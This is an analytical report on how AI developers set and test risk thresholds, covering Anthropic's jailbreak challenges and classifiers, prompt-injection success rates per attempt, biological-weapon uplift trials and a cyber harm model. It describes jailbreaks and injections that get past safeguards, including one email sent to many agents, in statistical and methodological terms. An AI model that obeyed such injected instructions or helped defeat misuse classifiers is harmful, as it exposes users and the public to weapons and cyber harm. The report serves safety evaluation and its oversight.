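Developers test hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to narrow this gap by getting more information from each prompt. A prompt that fails once may succeed on a later try, so they estimate its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. Two prompts that both failed once may have probabilities of one in a million and one in 30.

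With these probabilities, a developer no longer has to assume every attempt is equally dangerous. If it expects n prompts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each sent once, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work.

The most dangerous prompts at deployment may be too rare to appear in the test, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the worst ones that do. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test and convert each one, p, to −log(−log p). The converted values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare the prompts are. They extend the line to forecast the probability for the worst prompt in, say, 90,000. When they forecast that figure from 900 prompts asking for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of their forecasts were within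 a factor of ten of the true value.

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can change the result of a gate. A forecast of 0.02% meets a threshold of 0.051%, but the true value could be 0.2%. Across all of Jones and colleagues' tests of the worst misuse prompt, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are the errors that would cause a false pass. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes fewer resources than checking whether an answer would be useful. Their simulated attackers didn't adapt, and the deployment prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. A developer can therefore use the forecasts as a warning that a system will fail at scale, but a low forecast doesn't show that the system would withstand a determined attacker.

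### The attacker's budget

The number of attempts in the formula represents the *attacker's budget*, meaning the attempts, time, skill and money that an attacker can spend. The Fable 5.1 system card describes tests with several budgets. The benchmark stops at 15 attempts, and the adaptive prompt-injection attacker gets many more. In an internal test of safeguards against cyberattacks, an AI attacker can make 400 calls to the model and learns when the safeguards have blocked it. External testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a *universal jailbreak*, meaning a way past the safeguards that works for most questions in a field.

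Anthropic describes its adaptive prompt-injection tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and are more likely to be caught the more often they try. These differences are a good reason to allow fewer attempts when testing for an attack on one well-monitored target.

It is less convincing for attacks sent to many targets. The same card points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07% per attempt, the chance that at least one of a thousand agents obeys the email is about 50% if outcomes are independent. Identical agents tend to react alike, so the email may work on none of them or on many. Either way, a developer who counts only the attempts on each inbox will underestimate how many attempts the attacker can make. Suspending accounts doesn't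 help much either, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the developer.

Buyers can compare a product with their own budget only if its developer publishes attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that only Anthropic published these rates. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 from a test with known attacks. Meta reported no results by number of attempts, and Google published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3.

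### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards: a standard without a number

In the most detailed public case, Anthropic decided against a numerical threshold. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company considered its protections strong enough against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies when a model may be able to give significant help with such weapons to people with a basic scientific education.

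The policy required safeguards that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic found it hard to turn this into a number because nobody has solid real-world statistics on how often AI would help someone make such a weapon, or on the expected damage. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected stricter readings that would require safeguards to be 100% effective or to cover every unlikely route, because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic aimed to end that.

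One successful prompt injection may be enough to steal a file, but the company assumed that an attacker trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The main danger in the weapons case is therefore a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and accurate. The effort needed to find one is a more useful measure for a gate than the share of single prompts that get through.

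Anthropic measured that effort in a public challenge. Participants tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons while *classifiers*, which are separate AI models, monitored the conversation and blocked dangerous content. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's.

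These results support the claim that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find. Anthropic acknowledges that they don't show the released system was equally strong. The company tested earlier classifiers and planned to release smaller ones, set to block fewer harmless requests. Attackers also had little experience with such defences at the time and would probably improve.

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. In the challenge, jailbroken answers scored lower on average for detail than an unprotected model's answers on seven of the eight questions, and higher on the other. Participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so stopping early may explain part of the gap.

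Block rates on single prompts are a poor guide to the effort a universal jailbreak takes. Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of them. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 26% chance of getting at least one answer in 100 tries. However, 10,000 variations on 25 questions are far from independent, and the attacker needs many answers. On a set of attacks from the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, the release candidate blocked 98.3% and an earlier system 93.1%. Even so, the earlier system had withstood thousands of hours of attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak.

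### Was the resistance sufficient?

The answer depends partly on how quickly Anthropic can repair its defences. A jailbreak that takes one skilled person 50 hours is available to everyone once that person publishes it, so the relevant measure is the combined effort of everyone looking for one. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for 50 hours' work, and hired firms to watch for black-market sales. In one test of its repair process, the company trained a classifier on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, though releasing one could take days. Wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

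From this evidence, Anthropic expected that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is the closest the company came to a numerical threshold. Over a 60-day weapons project, it would mean at most six to 12 days of access. The interruptions would seriously hinder an attacker who needs advice throughout the project, but much less so one who can ask a few dozen questions in a day and then work from the answers. Anthropic considered the second case less likely but said it couldn't be confident. Its argument that its safeguards are sufficient therefore depends more on an assumption about how people build weapons than on any block rate.

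A preliminary trial tested whether one jailbreak, developed by an expert, provided *uplift*, meaning that people did better at a task with the model than without it. Twenty-four people with a scientific background but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight used only internet search, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had the safeguarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak and search groups' scores did not differ significantly.

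The unprotected model's advantage is the stronger finding, especially since Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. It suggests that this jailbreak removed much of the model's usefulness. The similarity between the jailbreak and search groups is weaker evidence because each group had only eight people. At that size, a standard comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large, so the trial could have missed moderate help from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the model as much.

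The evidence supports the conclusion that Anthropic met the standard as it interpreted it, by putting a significant obstacle in the way of the most likely attack. But a regulator couldn't tell from this evidence whether the probability of catastrophic misuse stayed below a stated figure.

### How the two kinds of threshold treat the same result

In another test, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. It succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic says the difference can't be distinguished from noise, and under a threshold based on sampling variance, the two models would rightly count as equal.

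Suppose instead that the developer will accept a 5% chance of any success in 200 attempts. The rate per attempt must then be no higher than 0.026%. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.07% and Opus 5's was 0.18%, so both exceed this limit. The two successes against Fable 5.1 came in different scenarios, so the attacker broke one scenario in seven within its budget.

A larger test would lower the noise threshold but not the 0.026% threshold, which depends on how much harm a success would do and how many attempts the attacker can make. If the developer could reliably stop attackers after 20 attempts, for example, the 0.026% threshold would rise to 0.26%.

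Even zero successes in 2,800 attempts would not have been enough, because the upper bound would still have been 0.11%, about four times the limit. The developer would need about 11,700 attempts with no successes, spread over many more than 14 scenarios. If it can't run that many, it has to reduce the attacker's budget or the harm a successful attack can do, because it can't loosen the threshold to suit the size of its test.

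## Anthropic's biological-weapons thresholds for Claude Opus 4

Strong safeguards add to the cost of running a model and block some harmless questions, so a developer needs a way to decide which models require them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it based that decision partly on tests of how much each model could help someone obtain a biological weapon. Anthropic stated a threshold for most of the tests in the models' joint system card. At the time, these thresholds were the fullest public example of a developer expressing a dangerous ability as test scores. The company has since dropped or replaced many of them.

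Anthropic used most of the scores to judge whether a model could give novices significant help with weapons, which would make ASL-3 safeguards necessary. The next level, ASL-4, concerns models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme. Anthropic measured this help against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, and focused on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic.

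### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Most of the tests in the card are *rule-out* tests. A model that scores below the threshold presumably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that scores above it may or may not have it. *Rule-in* tests are harder, and a high score on one is evidence that the model has the ability. They usually involve trials with people, which are slow and expensive.

One pair of tests had both a rule-out and a rule-in threshold. The model worked as an agent on long virology tasks, planning how to obtain a pathogen and writing the laboratory protocols. A score below 50% ruled out the ASL-3 ability, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything in between called for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, above the rule-in threshold, and 72% on the other, between the two thresholds. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both between the thresholds.

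Anthropic correctly concluded that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", but its stated aim was to rule ASL-3 *out* for Sonnet 4, and the threshold for that was 50%. These tests did neither, so Anthropic needed other evidence to rule it out.

The virology scores also use the best of the model's five attempts, and the choice of statistic can matter as much as the threshold. On a separate set of questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it would have scored 0.81 if Anthropic had taken the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic used the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. A novice with five virology protocols would have the same difficulty, although a generous score is the more cautious choice in a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability.

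### The grounds for each number

Anthropic kept some thresholds and results secret, but shared its full assessment with outside testers. It published these for ASL-3:

| Test | Threshold | Ground | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a weapon, with or without the model | Uplift of 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more is significant added risk | Threat analysis | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
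| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | Not stated | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Average of human experts | Above | Above |
| Knowledge of biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Experts' answers | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | Full success for at least one pathogen | What an attacker would need | Not reached | Not reached |
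| LAB-Bench, a public biology test | Human level on all four chosen parts | Human scores | Human level on three | Near human level |
| Expert red-teaming | None | Expert judgement | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

Three of these thresholds are minimum benchmark scores based on human performance, but Anthropic set them at different levels. A model reached the Virology Capabilities Test threshold by equalling the average expert, while on the knowledge questions it had to match or beat the experts more than 80% of the time. A model exactly as good as an expert would beat the expert on about half the questions, which is roughly what both models did. Anthropic described 17 of 33 as well below the threshold of concern. However, the danger is a novice with an expert adviser, and a model could be that adviser without reaching this threshold.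 Anthropic also considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

Two of the thresholds require a model to meet several conditions at once. In the test on DNA orders, the model had to design fragments that would work and also get past the manufacturers' checks. Every model met one of these conditions, but none met both. Requiring both makes sense because an attacker would need both. The combined requirement for LAB-Bench is harder to justify. Opus 4 matched or beat people at understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning, but it stayed below the threshold because it did far worse at interpreting figures.

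For red-teaming, specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the models for three days and reported whether a release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. An open-ended judgement like this is hard to reproduce, since another team could read the same conversations and reach the opposite conclusion.

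Anthropic had less basis for its ASL-4 thresholds. Outside partners suggested lower and upper bounds for six computational biology tasks, and the models scored clearly below the lower bound on four of them. The creative-biology questions had no clear threshold, so Anthropic treated a score similar to that of its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as weak evidence of safety. It warned that models could cross an important threshold unnoticed through gradual changes, which is again the drifting baseline problem. Opus 4 scored 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. Six months later, Anthropic reported 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and called it a slight increase over the previous models' 0.49.

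### The uplift trial

In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Uplift is the average score of a group with a model divided by the control group's average.

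The control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in the previous round, had an uplift of 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric.

The thresholds came from Anthropic's threat analysis. An uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It still applied a similar threshold to the written plans and called this conservative.

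Whether it was conservative depends on how a plan's score relates to the chance of carrying out the plan. If a better plan helps little in the laboratory, the trial overstates the danger. However, when every step of a project must succeed, small improvements can multiply. If the score were the chance of getting each of three independent steps right, a rise from 25% to 63% would increase the chance of getting all three right from 1.6% to 25%, a 16-fold uplift. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which it did not publish.

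### Testing the numbers

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, noticed that the upper threshold, five times the control group's 25%, would require a score of 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, but if the maximum is 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4 times, and no model, however dangerous, could have reached the threshold for significant risk. The lower threshold of 2.8 times corresponds to a score of 70%, which a group could reach.

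The alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, doesn't solve the problem. If raw uplift is the difference between the two scores, the group with the model would need to score 105%. Ho and Berg guess that Anthropic divided the difference by the score of the group with the model. In that case, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold uplift, because 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and Opus 4's raw uplift was 0.60.

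A ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's average score. With the Opus 4 group at 63%, the uplift would have exceeded 2.8 times if the control group had averaged less than 22.5%. In a group of nine, one person scoring 23 percentage points lower would have been enough.

How much chance could have affected the result depends on the meaning of "±", which Anthropic doesn't explain. It could be the standard error of the average, half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores varied. To get the standard error of the uplift, one divides each group's standard error by its average, adds the squares of the two results, takes the square root and multiplies by the uplift. This is only an approximation when the errors are large. With nine people per group, it gives:

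| Meaning of "±" | Standard error of Opus 4's uplift (2.53) | Distance from 2.8 | Standard error of Sonnet 4's uplift (1.70) | Distance from 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.4 | 0.2 standard errors | 1.0 | 1.1 standard errors |
| Half of a 95% interval | 0.7 | 0.4 standard errors | 0.5 | 2.2 standard errors |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.6 standard errors | 0.3 | 3.3 standard errors |

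Opus 4 is within one standard error of the 2.8 threshold however "±" is read, so the trial couldn't show which side it was on. The trial clearly rules out Sonnet 4 reaching the threshold if "±" is a standard deviation, but not if it is a standard error.

The first reading, that the 13 points are a standard error, is unlikely if scores run from 0% to 100%. In a group of nine, it implies a standard deviation of 39 points. That is close to the maximum for a group averaging 25%, which would occur only if a quarter of the members wrote perfect plans and the rest scored zero. The trial therefore probably separated Sonnet 4 from the threshold. But Anthropic also disclosed that the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one, so even a precise result could lead to a false pass.

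### An expert average that every model had passed

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about solving problems in virology laboratories, often with images. In the version Anthropic used, a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and Anthropic considered the threshold reached if a model matched that score.

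Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 all exceeded the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and the other two without them, so the threshold could not have helped it decide which models needed those safeguards. The threshold had quickly become obsolete. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Claude models went from scoring below the experts to comfortably above them within a year.

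Anthropic declared the test saturated. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, because the best score they knew of was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, which left plenty of room for improvement. The threshold was no longer useful, but the test could still distinguish between models. Opus 4.1 later scored 42.9%, and Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, more than twice the 22.1% that Anthropic still listed as the threshold. A higher threshold might have been useful, but the experts' average gives no reason to choose 40% over 60%. Choosing between them would require evidence of what novices can do with a model at each score.

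Ho and Berg consider a low score on such a test good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score very hard to interpret. Once every new model passes the floor, the test produces only high scores.

### The decision

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2 standard. An internal team wrote a report on the models' abilities, and a second team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy that sets these standards, then decided which safeguards each model needed.

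Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the threat analysis's acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out the ASL-3 ability. In the calibration laboratories' terms, Anthropic treated 2.8 as a tolerance limit and kept a guard band below it, but never stated the band's width. The two decisions show only that the effective acceptance limit was somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53. With an error of about half a point, a guard band was sensible, and Anthropic could have chosen its width before the trial.

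The trial may not have been decisive in any case. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were required and start improving them through use. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold.

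The thresholds therefore mattered more for Sonnet 4, where a mistake would have meant releasing a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", but the model had exceeded the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks and the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. The case for releasing it under ASL-2 was based on the uplift trial, the red-teaming and the gap between it and Opus 4. That evidence is reasonable, but someone applying the published thresholds one by one would have recorded several tests as inconclusive.

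Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' tests and concluded that they don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They criticised Anthropic for not explaining where its uplift thresholds came from and for not publishing the rubric. They wrote that secrecy about dangerous details could explain some of these omissions, but hardly the missing range of scores. They also noted that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result leads to costly restrictions.

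Ho and Berg nevertheless found Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the same weak evidence couldn't rule the danger out. Caution is the right response to a failed rule-out test when a false pass could contribute to a pandemic and a false block mostly costs money and causes inconvenience. Anthropic's openness also made the criticism possible. Ho and Berg found no thresholds for individual tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

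### From written plans to the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without an instructor and had to figure out which materials to use. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

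The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When planning its size, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

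The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated an uplift of 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

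Both intervals end just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. The uplift on the main measure would have reached 2.8 times if about 14 people in the AI group had finished, instead of four. This somewhat supports Anthropic's claim that applying the threshold to written plans was conservative. However, the result can't be used to convert one kind of uplift into the other, because the tasks, participants and choice of models all differed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but they forbade the participants from studying outside the sessions. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. No such trial can show that 2.8 is the right limit, because that depends on how much extra risk is acceptable.

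AI seems to help novices more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covered eight sets of these tasks, on which people could spend up to 13 hours, and found that novices did substantially better with AI than with the internet alone. According to Scale Labs, which helped run the study, novices with AI outscored trained experts on several of the tests.

The laboratory trial's logs contain some possible reasons for the difference. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to spot such errors. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn from a video than from text.

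The control group, however, did much better than expected at growing cells, which many people assume takes personal instruction, so hands-on skill was not always the obstacle. Anthropic had also seen everyone do surprisingly well in a 2024 pilot with eight people and fairly basic protocols, where AI made no visible difference. A threshold based on the assumed difficulty of laboratory work could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the task.

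### What replaced the thresholds

For Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, Anthropic kept the same thresholds but ran only automated tests. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company's policy required full testing only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it, meaning either at least four times the effective computing power on automated tests of risky abilities or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic also corrected the Opus 4 card, which had shown the wrong scores for two of the criteria in the test on DNA orders.

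In the November 2025 card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic described its thresholds for individual tests as "a useful reference point". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide the safety level on all the evidence, so reaching a threshold would inform their judgement but not determine the result. This matches what Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

The tests for Opus 4.5 no longer included the trial with novices. The model would have ASL-3 safeguards anyway, so the open question was whether it needed ASL-4. In the new trial, people with doctorates had to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic registered in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18, would be an important sign of growing ability. Both thresholds could be reached, unlike the earlier trial's threshold of 5 times.

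With Opus 4.5, the experts scored 66.8%, an uplift of 1.97 times, and made 5.8 critical errors on average. One more percentage point would have taken the uplift over the threshold of 2. Anthropic had treated 2.53 as too close to 2.8 for Opus 4, but it accepted 1.97 here and did not require ASL-4 safeguards. It argued that the thresholds were highly conservative because even a single critical error would probably make a protocol fail. The number of errors supports this, but Anthropic had again judged how much margin was enough after seeing the result.

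The control group's performance also affected the outcome. Participants had four days in this trial and two in an earlier one with Opus 4, and the extra time raised the control group's score from about 27% to 34%. Anthropic rightly compared each model with its own control group, but the same ratio represents a larger absolute gain when the control group scores higher. A threshold of "2 times" is therefore incomplete without a stated time limit.

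In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had met or crossed every ASL-3 threshold except the one on DNA orders. These included the threshold for the first virology task, although the model scored 79%, just under the 80% needed for rule-in. The older Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had scored 84.5% and 89% on the same task, so a more capable model could score on either side of the threshold. Most of the automated ASL-4 tests could no longer rule anything out either. Anthropic dropped the saturated tests and relied mainly on trials with people and on red-teaming, but warned that the margin for ruling out ASL-4 was narrowing.

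Anthropic had not returned to ASL-2 for its largest models by July 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5 with ASL-3 protections. Under two new categories, it treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2).

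## From expected harm to a cyber threshold: a 2026 proposal

Anthropic didn't publish the threat analysis behind its uplift thresholds, so outsiders can't check how much harm an uplift of 2.8 times would cause. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes a procedure that would provide an estimate. It starts with a limit on harm and uses a *risk model*, which traces the routes from an AI system's abilities to harm and estimates how likely each step is. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated harm exceeds the limit.

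The paper still recommends that companies base their decisions mainly on capability tests, because estimates of harm are unreliable. These estimates rest largely on modelling and judgement, and a company that wants to release a system can pick assumptions that produce a low figure. For the same reason, the paper recommends that risk thresholds inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it.

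*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to cyberattacks. It proposes a minimum threshold that all developers could share and outsiders could check, because the companies' own thresholds were hard to compare. OpenAI's threshold described abilities, such as automating an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's described additional harm "at severe scale". Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its policy's thresholds in February 2026.

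### The harm model

For each kind of attack, the expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the share that succeed and h is the harm per success. The additional harm from AI is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack. Anterola and colleagues then multiply this sum by an *exposure factor* that depends on who has access to the model. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public online service, and lower when the developer restricts access.

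One of the proposal's ten kinds of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The proposal assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a baseline of $100 billion a year. It then assumes that AI adds 5,000 attempts a year, 60% of which succeed, for an additional $12 billion.

| Input | Value | Source |
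|---|---|---|
| Worldwide harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Published estimate |
| Division of that harm among ten kinds of attack | For example, $100 billion for ransomware against large companies | Authors' guess, adjusted to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2–20%, depending on the attack | Authors' guess |
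| Success rate of the extra attempts | 12–30% for common attacks, 60% for attacks on large companies | Authors' guess, except that the 60% comes from a simulated attack |
| Exposure factor | 2 if anyone can download the model, 1 for public access, 0.001–0.09 for vetted customers, about 0 for internal use | Authors' guess |

The published estimate, by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, combines victim surveys with cybersecurity spending. It is far above the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

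For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the additional harm with public access comes to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with the $1 billion threshold that Californian law applies to a single incident. To stay below that threshold, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The limit rises to 7.4% if the baseline is $100 billion and falls to 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

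Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and make a strong claim only about public access, where the expected harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of baselines. They assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If AI defences cancelled all the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing, $18.25 billion of extra harm would remain. These checks don't vary the guesses about how AI changes attacks on large companies.

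The result for vetted customers is more sensitive to its assumptions. The estimate of $0.32 billion would make restricted access acceptable, but it assumes that vetting leaves only 0.9% of the exposure to criminals who attack large companies. Nobody has measured how much of that exposure vetting leaves, and if it left 5%, the total would exceed $1 billion.

The calculation also counts only the extra attempts and assumes that AI doesn't help existing attackers succeed more often. If existing ransomware gangs also reached a 60% success rate, the 55,000 attempts would cause $132 billion in harm, which is $32 billion above the baseline instead of $12 billion. Making the same change for all six kinds of attack in which AI raises the success rate would bring the total to about $164 billion and the required exposure to 0.6%.

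### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Anterola and colleagues say that a mature version of their model should replace their guesses with measurements and structured expert estimates. Experts often supply estimates when data are scarce, but can be biased and overconfident. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends formal procedures, training in estimating probabilities, and panels with varied backgrounds.

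The best-known procedure is the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates over repeated rounds with feedback. Pilgram and colleagues used it for their privacy thresholds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called *IDEA* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert makes estimates alone, the group discusses the differences, each expert revises privately, and the organisers combine the revised estimates.

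For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Asking for the range and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The questions link a test score to a step in an attack. For example, if a certain coding task is the hardest that a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to develop a given type of malware? Experts answer this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating test performance to risk.

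A *Monte Carlo simulation* then draws a random value for each quantity from an expert's range, combines the values into an annual loss, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible losses, which can show, for example, that damage has a 10% chance of exceeding a certain amount. Anterola and colleagues skipped this step, so they give single figures without a range for the combined uncertainty.

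Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried the procedure on nine attack scenarios. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make and justify 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A model of one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

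The human experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. This is a serious problem for setting thresholds, because a threshold usually concerns abilities that models are only starting to show. The simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans and were more certain, especially about highly capable models. There is no record of such attacks to check the estimates against, so the narrower ranges are not evidence of greater accuracy.

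Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think their results are most useful for showing where experts disagree, which a verdict of "significant risk" would hide. Reducing the results to one figure can easily hide that disagreement too, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that simplified risk scores can end a discussion too early.

### The proposed trigger

To turn the harm model into a threshold, Anterola and colleagues needed a test of the relevant ability. They applied three of Murray and colleagues' criteria. The test should be unsaturated, meaning the best models still have room to improve on it. Independent groups should have validated it, and it should measure something close to the harm.

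| Test | Best result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | About 93% | Rejected as saturated |
| CyberGym, OpenAI's own version | 81.8% | Rejected as saturated and not independent |
| CyberGym, all 1,507 real software flaws | About 20% | Candidate |
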